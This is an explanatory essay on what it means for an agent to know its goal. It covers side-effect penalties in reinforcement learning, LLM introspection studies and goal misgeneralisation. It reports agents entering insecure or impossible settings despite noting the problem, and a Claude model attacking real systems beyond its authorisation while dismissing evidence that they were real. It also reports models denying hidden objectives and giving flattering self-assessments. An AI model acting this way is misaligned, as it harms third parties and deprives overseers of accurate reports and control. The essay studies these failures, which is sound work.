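Designers of reinforcement learning agents have looked for ways to prevent side effects without listing them. One idea is to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails if the task requires an irreversible change. A robot that makes an omelette can't unbreak the eggs, so it loses the reward whether or not it also permanently damages the kitchen.

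Krakovna and colleagues start from the thought that side effects matter because we may want something else done later in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase can't be asked to put flowers in it. Their agent receives an auxiliary reward for how well it could perform an unknown future task from the state it is in:

auxiliary reward = β × average over future tasks of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the future task would take, γ is the discount, and β sets how much future tasks matter. The agent receives the full auxiliary reward when the current task ends and smaller amounts before then. A future task that has become impossible adds nothing to this reward.

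The future tasks are simply all the states that someone might want the agent to reach, equally weighted. Suppose that half of them require an intact vase, that each one still possible from the desk contributes 0.5, and that β is 2. Counting only the auxiliary reward at the end of the trip, the corridors compare as follows:

Corridor A: 0.81 × (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 1.22

Corridor B: 0.66 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.31

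The robot now takes corridor B, although nobody told it to avoid breaking vases.

The method can also give the robot a reason to interfere with people. If a person is about to eat a plate of sushi, future tasks involving the sushi will soon be impossible, so the robot has a reason to take the plate away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one that has done nothing. The real robot gets credit for a future task only up to what the idle one could still achieve, so it gains nothing by saving the sushi. In small grid worlds, the version without this comparison interfered, while the version with it avoided both interference and unnecessary damage.

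Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation works in a similar way, but it penalises any change in what the agent could achieve, including gains:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Each Qᵢ is the agent's action value for some auxiliary goal. Surprisingly, Turner and colleagues found that these goals could be chosen at random. Breaking things or seizing new powers affects how well an agent can achieve so many goals that almost any selection will include some that are affected.

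### Avoiding what one can't describe

These methods suggest that value functions alone can make an agent avoid a side effect it cannot describe. The value robot could store 1.22 and 1.31 in place of 0.81 and 0.66, and its choice would then spare the vase, even though neither number is about vases. But during training the robot would need observations that distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, and values for goals that depend on the difference.

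With enough such values, the line between values and a model starts to blur. Suppose that putting flowers in the vase is worth 0.5 to the robot if the vase survives its next action and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot's stored value for cutting a corner is 0.36 for that goal, then with a discount of 0.9 and a probability *p* that the vase survives:

0.9 × p × 0.5 = 0.36, so p = 0.8

An observer can therefore work out from the robot's values that cutting the corner breaks the vase one time in five. With values for every possible goal state, the observer could usually solve for the whole table of transitions. But the robot can't do this algebra, so if someone wrapped the vase in foam, the robot would keep avoiding the corner until it relearned its values.

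Delayed side effects are harder to handle. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some methods compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Users of attainable utility methods often add a simulation of what would happen later if the agent stopped acting, which requires a model of the environment. The agent then receives the penalty as soon as it opens the door, but it still has no incentive to close it.

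Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with one that has done nothing from the beginning, before the door was open. This solves the problem, but it requires tracking what would have happened to the house without the agent. Their algorithm does this by moving an imaginary idle agent forward step by step, which requires a simulator or a model. So stored values can show that something has been lost, but separating the damage the agent caused from what would have happened anyway seems to require prediction somewhere in the system.

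*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to effects on people's beliefs. A robot in a simulated kitchen takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal. It finishes sooner if it puts everything back in the same cupboard, but a person who wants the dishes will look for them in the old place. Klassen and colleagues changed the robot's reward to include the value of the final state for the person, given what the person had and hadn't seen. The robot, trained by Q-learning, then put each item back where it came from. It also walked around a "wet floor" sign that it would otherwise have knocked over, leaving the person to slip.

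This robot avoids creating false beliefs, although nothing in it represents a belief, because Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand and computed their values. They, not the robot, supplied the knowledge of how a misplaced dish misleads someone. They also point out that the robot has no reason to avoid a false belief that doesn't make the person worse off. Stored values may be all an agent needs to avoid a side effect that designers can evaluate in advance, but avoiding one that nobody foresaw requires either a broad set of goals that happens to cover it or an agent that can predict it.

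### Agents that see the problem and carry on

Modern language models can describe many side effects, so ignorance is often a poor explanation for the harm they do. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks that a sensible assistant would question or refuse. In some, a harmless instruction leads to something harmful, such as posting the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Others leave out important details, and the rest are contradictory or impossible. Another model judged whether each agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it succeeded.

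| Kind of task | Agent pursued it blindly | Agent carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing details | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These figures don't measure how often the agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked it. The models are also more than a year old. In one run, a user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was unsafe and unrealistic, then entered 20,000 because the user had asked for it. Another user wanted to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but entered the insecure one.

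In other runs, the agents never raised the question. GPT-4.1 read the threatening message and reasoned only about where to click to copy it. When Shayegani and colleagues added an instruction to pause before each step and reflect on the context, GPT-4.1's rate of blind pursuit fell from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent. The instruction contained no new facts about the tasks, so in the runs that it changed, the models must already have had what they needed to recognise the problem but had not used it, like the overtrained rats that still knew what the lever produced.

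### Evidence that a model explained away

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the internet it had reached was a simulation and carried on for many hours.

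Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have identified the systems as real. It showed fresh copies of the model the responses that Mythos 5 had received from the systems, one at a time and out of context. The copies classified 79 per cent of the responses as evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real on about 1 per cent of its actions.

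Part of that gap may be reasonable, since the fresh copies hadn't read the assurance that there was no internet access. But the assurance can't explain why the model's answers changed over time. Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That figure later fell close to zero, even though the evidence kept accumulating.

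Anthropic also edited the record and let the model continue. When there were clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It took the harmful action in about 45 per cent of runs either way. The model stopped following its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

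Disregard fits these results best, perhaps combined with giving little weight to harm that was likely but not certain. Ignorance doesn't fit, because the model could interpret the evidence correctly, and neither does complete indifference, because an unambiguous statement deterred it. Anthropic similarly attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. Using tools that interpret the model's internal activity, it found only weak signs that the model privately doubted what it was saying.

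The model seems to have acted this way partly because it tended to continue what it had started. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The same tendency appeared in another incident, in which an internal research model lost its assigned target and began to attack other people's systems. When Anthropic replayed the moment the target disappeared, but gave the model permission to end a broken task, it gave up within four turns in every run.

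In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, by contrast, the model recognised that its target was a real company and foresaw what it was affecting, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic then built an exercise that recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

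## What counts as knowing a goal?

Claude Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence that its targets were real, but it disregarded that evidence during the attack. Whether it knew what it was doing depends on what counts as knowing. One might say that an agent knows a goal if it can reliably achieve it, recognise when it has done so, predict what the goal requires and brings about, pursue it by new means, revise it on learning what it involves, or state it. An agent can pass any one of these tests and fail another:

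| Test | An agent that passes it | A test that the same agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | The value robot, which delivers water on every trip | Predicting: it stores nothing about the vase, or even the water |
| Recognising success | A diner who can tell a good soufflé from a bad one | Predicting: he has no idea what making one involves |
| Predicting | An injured climber who can describe every stage of an ascent and its dangers | Achieving: she can't climb |
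| Using new means | The wall-follower, which gets out of mazes it has never seen | Revising: it heads for the exit even if the exit is no longer worth reaching |
| Revising | A rat that presses a lever less after the pellets have made it ill | Stating: it has no language |
| Stating | A small child who announces that he will be a barrister like his aunt | Predicting: he doesn't know what barristers do |

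### Knowing how

The best-known case for treating an ability as knowledge comes from Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that knowing how to do something does not amount to knowing facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments. One is that if acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, nobody would ever get started, because considering a fact can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, and so would require considering another fact first. Ryle also thought that no set of facts would be enough to turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one.

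The regress applies to machines too. The prediction robot works out where a corridor leads by reading its table, but it has no second table for predicting what will happen if it reads the first. At some point it must be able to use what it has stored without first predicting the result. The central argument can therefore require an agent to anticipate only the results of the acts by which it pursues its goal, not the results of everything it does, including its own anticipating.

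In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing that some particular way of swimming is a way for you to swim. They avoid the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact to use it. In an earlier example from Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, but still shows that she knows turning it opens the door.

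The obvious objection to Stanley and Williamson's view is that an instructor could point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner would then know the relevant fact but might still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she doesn't know it in a practical way. Critics find this answer obscure, or suspect that "in a practical way" just means "with know-how". Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. On this proposal, if a robot's floor plan were stored in a file that its motor controller couldn't read, the robot would know about the route without knowing how to follow it.

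The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* raises a related objection, that talk of "apprehending" or "entertaining" a fact never explains why the resulting action succeeds. This objection has some force against theories of the human mind but less against the prediction robot, because an engineer can trace how a row of the table makes the wheels turn.

Neither side would credit the value robot with much knowledge of its goal. Stanley and Williamson would require it to represent corridor A as a way of delivering water, but it has only a value for the corridor, 0.81. Ryle distinguished intelligent skill from habit, in which each performance copies the last. His example of skill was a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests each foothold and is ready for surprises. Each of the robot's trips copies the last, so by Ryle's distinction they are habit. Shepherd (2021), in *The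 Shape of Agency*, similarly says that agents control their behaviour if it repeatedly and flexibly matches their plans, but the value robot has no plans. Shepherd also argues that skill often depends on knowledge but doesn't strictly require it.

Reliable achievement therefore looks too weak as a test of knowing a goal, even to philosophers who think that ability is a kind of knowledge. It can also identify the wrong goal. In the forum post *Goal-directedness*, Rogers describes wasps that fly into a trap baited with sugar water. Their behaviour reliably leads them into the trap, but they presumably want the sugar.

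### Knowing without looking

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. If someone asks why you are opening the window, you can answer without watching your hand to work out the reason.

In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he did. The shopper's knowledge of what he is doing is like his list, because it is a standard for his actions rather than a record of them.

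Donald Davidson objected that someone can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. His example is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man doubts that all ten are coming out legibly, but if they are, he is making them intentionally. The example seems right, but it concerns whether the man knows that he is succeeding. He has no doubt that he is trying to make ten copies.

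Anscombe's view implies that an agent which could discover its goal only by watching itself wouldn't know that goal in the way people usually know theirs. The value robot couldn't learn from its two numbers that it carries water. The prediction robot has something more like a shopping list, since its rule specifies deliveries and it can check a trip against it. But having such a rule isn't enough for Anscombe, who was describing people who can answer the question "Why?".

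The list also helps with a puzzle about language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found internal states that represented the next sub-task before the model began to write it. These states were in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. The researchers inserted these outputs into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. Its answer matched the next sub-task about 60 per cent of the time when the outputs came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90 per cent of the time when they came from three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the sub-task began.

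The researchers also moved the outputs from a program in one language to a program in another. The model then usually carried out the same sub-task with different code. This is a real but limited case of pursuing a goal by new means, since models of this size did not reliably persist when the researchers added unexpected obstacles.

This kind of network cannot carry a state forward for more tokens than it has layers left, yet its representation of the sub-task lasts longer than that. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that this happens because the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the code so far and computes what is left to do. When they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. Changing only the heads' record of progress had the predicted effect about 57 per cent of the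 time, so the explanation is incomplete.

Having a goal doesn't seem to require a single state that lasts from start to finish. A shopper who checks his list in every aisle still knows what he is shopping for, as long as he has the list. Some philosophers would disagree and deny that the model has a goal, because it has no such lasting state.

### When a goal applies and what follows from it

Michael Dummett held that understanding a word requires knowing both when it applies and what follows from applying it. Recognising success corresponds to the first kind of knowledge, and predicting consequences to the second. His example was "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. People applied it to anyone of German nationality and inferred that the person was cruel. Someone who knew only when to apply the word would not know that speakers used it to imply cruelty.

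Robert Brandom built a general account of content on this idea. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't grasp the concept, because it draws no conclusions from its squawk, such as that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. Brandom describes conceptual content as "inferentially articulated", which is close to the sense of "articulate" used here.

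A light that comes on when a glass of water reaches the desk is like the parrot. It detects success perfectly, but the detection isn't connected to any knowledge of what a delivery requires or leads to. Someone could also fail in the opposite way, by knowing a great deal about what follows from curing a disease but being unable to tell whether a patient has recovered.

The two halves can also fail to match, as they did with "Boche". A hospital might aim to make patients well and count itself successful whenever a patient goes home. If it concludes that everyone it sends home no longer needs care, it will be wrong about those it discharged too early. The hospital could pass a test of recognizing success by its own standard, and a test of making predictions about healthy people, and still have a muddled goal.

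Brandom's full theory requires more than connections between contents. He thinks only creatures who can give and ask for reasons have concepts, which excludes rats. But one can accept that a goal needs connections to its conditions and consequences without accepting that the connections must be in language. The rats that pressed less after an illness had made such a connection without language.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raise a more serious objection: if every inference helps determine a content, nobody fully grasps any content, and two people with different beliefs never share one. The same would be true of goals. Delivering a glass of water has endless consequences, so knowing the goal can't require knowing them all. It must require knowing only some, and which ones will depend on the decisions the agent faces.

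### Knowing part of a goal

Ryle observed that we say people partly know how to do something, but not that they partly know a fact. If knowing a goal is a kind of know-how, it should come in degrees. But coming in degrees is only weak evidence of know-how, because someone can also know part of the answer to a question, such as what achieving a goal will require. It is more useful to ask what someone who partly knows a goal is missing.

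Rogers imagines a weak chess program, Shallow Green, that knows the rules and is trying to win. It can tell exactly what each move does to the board and can recognise checkmate. But with about 30 legal moves a turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 30⁶ = 729 million sequences, so it can't work out most of what its moves lead to. It fails to win because its reasoning is limited, although in a sense the rules already give it all the information it needs.

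A player of liar's dice has a different problem, since the other players' dice are hidden and the player can't work out what they are by thinking. Rogers also describes an agent with false beliefs. Suppose Shallow Green has stored a winning strategy for an endgame with one of its knights, but it treats its two knights as different pieces. If the other knight survives instead, it may not recognise a position it already knows how to win.

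None of these gaps means that the program has the wrong goal. More time to think helps with the first, more information with the second, and a correction to the agent's model with the third.

Sometimes a goal covers only a limited range of situations, and an agent that can't say what the goal requires beyond them still knows all of it. Richard Ngo gives the example of putting a cup on a table. If it turned out that he had to bring about world peace first, he would forget about the cup rather than adopt world peace as a step towards his goal. Ngo thinks this is how thinking normally works, since a goal comes with assumptions about which cup, which table and which sorts of action. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually order ten to make sure that one arrives.

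Effort can't explain every case, though it could explain both of these, since bringing about world peace is too much effort for a cup. Suppose somebody saws the desk in half and the robot puts the water on one of the halves. There may be no answer to whether this achieves the goal until the owner decides, in which case an agent that can't answer isn't ignorant of anything. A test of recognition is therefore fair only in cases where the goal determines an answer.

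John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is a further difficulty. He argues that what people want depends on latent variables in their own models, which they infer rather than observe directly, and that these variables may not correspond to anything in the world. In 1480, for example, a ship left Bristol to look for the island of Brasil, which maps of the time showed west of Ireland. The island doesn't exist, but the sailors could still have planned a route to it, tried another course when the first failed, and given up once they learned the truth.

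In a case like this, the agent's model helps it to reach the goal and is also needed to say what the goal is. The wish to find Brasil also shows that an agent can have an articulate goal that is impossible to achieve, which is another reason not to make achievement the test of knowing a goal.

### Models that describe their own training

People usually find out what someone is aiming at by asking, and language models can answer too. In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as always choosing the riskier option, without ever describing it. They then asked the models about themselves, using questions that gave no hint of the behaviour, and the models could often describe what they had learned to do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) quotes one that had learned from insecure programs as saying, "The code I write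 is insecure."

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with smaller, openly available models. One was a game in which the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a secret word without using it first. The last column shows how often the answers reflected the trained behaviour.

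| What the examples showed | A typical question afterwards | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | Does the model prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Is the model's code secure or insecure? | 82% |
| Getting a person to say "ring" | Which word does it want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting a person to say "spring" | Which word does it want the user to say? | 68% |

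The game comes closest to a goal, because the model is steering a conversation towards an outcome. But Bozoukov and colleagues found that they could produce nearly all of these self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. Training may simply push the model towards the idea of risk, so that it both chooses risky gambles and answers "risk" when asked, without the answer depending on the choices.

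Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder task. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The characters had five weights each, but suppose Macbeth has only two when choosing a flat: 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area is worth 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 52 to him. A flat that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 36, so he chooses the first.

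The models were trained only on the choices, not on the weights behind them. When asked how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character, their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the training, the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The models also never made a choice and reported a weight in the same conversation, so they couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices. Training them to report some characters' weights raised the correlation for other characters to about 0.75.

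Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method to follow a model through training. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So at 1,000 steps the model was acting on preferences that it couldn't yet report accurately.

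### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

A true report about oneself may still be a guess. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate the difference between knowing and guessing. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. A language model can sometimes state its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its text is, but its answers follow the style of the text, which anyone could read, rather than the setting itself.

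Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of private advantage in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether it would give an even number, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about it. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story. The researchers suggest that a model might predict itself by working out its answer internally and then checking the relevant feature. If so, it would learn what it is going to do but not its reasons, which include its goals.

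An agent's report about its own state may not depend on that state, even if nobody else could have made the report. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this "causal bypassing" in the forum post *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, training a model to take risks might also store the sentence "I am risk-seeking". The model would then keep producing that sentence even if it stopped taking risks.

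They thought one experiment largely avoided the problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researcher inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did, and the researcher concluded that they have a limited form of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added cases where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often mistook these for insertions, which suggests they were noticing something unusual rather than looking inward. Singh and his colleagues couldn't run the test on the original Claude models.

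Atkinson and colleagues tested for bypassing more directly. They compared 32 models whose reports matched their choices with 32 that chose about as well but reported badly, and measured how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions were more similar in the accurate reporters (0.34 against 0.08, where 1 means identical patterns). This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups overlap on this measure, so we can't yet use it to decide whether to trust a particular model.

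All these experiments concern narrow tendencies or single answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about broader ones, including how often a model would give up a correct answer under pressure, lie or break a rule. They tested nine models, three of them in two versions, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The figures are average correlations:

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
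|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The answers about itself were also more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when the model had only a description. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour.

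Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile this with the earlier successes. A model computes its answer to a particular question as it processes the question, so training can connect a report to that computation. How often the model gives way under pressure is a pattern across many conversations, which it doesn't represent in any single one. Many goals are like that pattern, because they show in what an agent does across varied situations. A model asked about its general goals is therefore likely to give a theory of what AI systems aim at.

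A model's reports about itself can also stop matching its behaviour when that behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them harmful in general, and then on the right answers. On scales from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after the second round. Their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The measure counts the worst of ten responses, so it isn't directly comparable with the ratings, but the two smaller models' self-reports clearly recovered more than their behaviour did. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models gives informative signals about their safety. It does,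 but on these figures, relying on the answers would have meant judging the models safe too early.

An agent's failure to state a goal is also poor evidence that it doesn't know the goal. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2025) gave models a hidden objective, and they denied it when questioned even though they were acting on it. People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that use a planted hint but don't mention it with participants in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1970s experiments, who confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

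### Which tests need a world model?

An agent can achieve a goal without a world model, as the value robot does. To recognise success, it needs only a representation of the state. Stating a goal can require even less, because the agent can repeat a stored sentence.

An agent can pursue a goal by new means without a world model if it finds those means by responding to what it senses, as the wall-follower and the thermostat do. It needs a model only if it has to choose the new means before trying them, as the prediction robot did when someone told it about the cabinet.

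An agent needs a world model, by definition, to predict what a goal would bring about, though a coarse model may be enough. It also needs one to revise a goal after learning what the goal involves, unless it learns this only by experiencing the consequences, as the value robot does.

The right test depends on the purpose. Someone who just wants a glass of water can reasonably care only about achievement. For deciding whether a goal is articulate, revision seems the best of the six tests, because it checks both that the agent can predict something about the goal and that the prediction affects what the agent does. An encyclopedia could pass a test of prediction alone. By the revision test, Mythos 5 had at least some of the relevant knowledge, because it abandoned its original route when someone told it outright that the system was live.

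Passing the test is stronger evidence than failing it, because an agent that can connect a goal to its consequences may still fail. A climber who learns that a route is more dangerous than she thought may go anyway because she wants the summit enough to accept the danger. A rat may need to taste a food again before the food's new value affects its behaviour. An experimenter should therefore try several pieces of news, including some that the agent has independent reason to care about, before concluding that it can't make the connection.

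Each piece of news also tests only one connection. If a robot stays where it is when it hears that nobody wants the water, it has connected the trip with the water, but it may still know nothing about the vase.

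## How can an observer tell what a learning system is aiming at?

An observer who tests the robot by telling it that nobody wants the water must already suspect that it is trying to get the water. With most learning systems, it is harder to know what to tell them. The designers know what they rewarded, but pursuing any of several goals may have earned the same rewards, and the system may have learned any of them.

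If the designers guess wrong, they may get goal misgeneralisation, in which the system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal they did not intend.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their best-known experiment, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin somewhere else, it still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

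An agent that fell into the first pit in an unfamiliar level would also have failed, but only through incompetence. Langosco and colleagues think failures like the one in CoinRun might be more dangerous, because the agent then uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent can learn an unintended goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In one game, an agent needed keys to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

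More varied training made the CoinRun agent go for the coin much more often, even when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training on the changed levels, without any information about reward there. The rewards from the original levels fit both goals equally well, so something in the learning method must have favoured the coin.

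### Did the agent have an aim beforehand?

In one sense, the agent must already have been aiming for the end of the level before anyone moved the coin. Training was over, so the network's weights determined how it would respond to any level, including levels nobody had built yet.

But a system can have a fixed set of responses without aiming at one outcome. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic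 seemed to value the wall, while the actor just kept moving right.

The coin wasn't completely irrelevant either. The agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

If the agent anticipated neither the coin nor the end of the level, it seems to have had definite dispositions but no definite aim. "It wants to reach the end" was a decent summary of those dispositions until someone made the wall permeable. An agent that predicted the coin and the end as separate outcomes could have preferred one to the other all along. A world model doesn't guarantee such a preference, though, because an agent that has never had to choose between two outcomes may have nothing in it that determines which it prefers.

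Even the designers' intention can be less definite than it looks. In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This counts as a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the reward they used didn't distinguish between the two.

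### Two rewards, one policy

Watching an agent in its training environment may never reveal its goal. Suppose, for example, that an agent can step left or right along a row of squares, and a trip ends when it reaches either the coin or the right-hand end. The discount is 0.9 a step, as before. The agent might be maximising any of three rewards: 1 for the coin, 1 for the end, or 1 for the coin plus 0.5 for the end.

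| Where things are | Reward for the coin | Reward for the end | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end, two steps away | Right | Right | Right |
| Coin two steps left, end two steps right | Left (0.9 against 0) | Right (0.9 against 0) | Left (0.9 against 0.45) |
| Coin eight steps left, end one step right | Left (0.48 against 0) | Right (1 against 0) | Right (0.5 against 0.48) |

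In the first layout, all three rewards produce the same policy. The first two rewards also produce the same action values, so an observer could not tell them apart even by reading a value learner's stored numbers. The second layout distinguishes the coin reward from the end reward, but only the third layout distinguishes the coin reward from the mixture.

So each change in the environment can rule out some goals, provided the observer thinks of a change under which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. No change can reveal some differences, such as whether the reward for the coin is 1 or 2, but these don't matter because they would never affect behaviour.

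A system's beliefs make its goal harder to infer from its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down on a busy road. The drone may have a bad goal, or it may have a good goal and a map that labels the road as the customer's address. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model.

As with the bets on the swing door, behaviour can reveal an agent's beliefs if the observer knows its goal. Levine's example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. Suppose that drug 1 can cure only one form of a disease and drug 2 only the other. The observer gradually increases the share of patients with the first form, tells the agent the share each time, and sees it switch to drug 1 at 40 per cent. At that point the two drugs must look equally good to it:

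0.4 × effectiveness of drug 1 = 0.6 × effectiveness of drug 2

If the agent cares only about the number of cures, it must believe that drug 1 is 1.5 times as effective as drug 2. But an agent that thought the drugs were equally effective and cared 1.5 times as much about patients with the first form would switch at the same point.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are entitled to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises his view. We can predict a rock's fall from the laws of physics, and a computer's behaviour from what its designers built it to do. For a person, it usually works better to take the "intentional stance", which means assuming that she is rational, working out what she should believe and want in her situation, and predicting that she will act accordingly.

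On this view, whether something is an agent depends on the observer. Martians who could calculate our every move from physics wouldn't need to think of us as agents. But how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour for a given observer is an objective fact.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues more or less reliably. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

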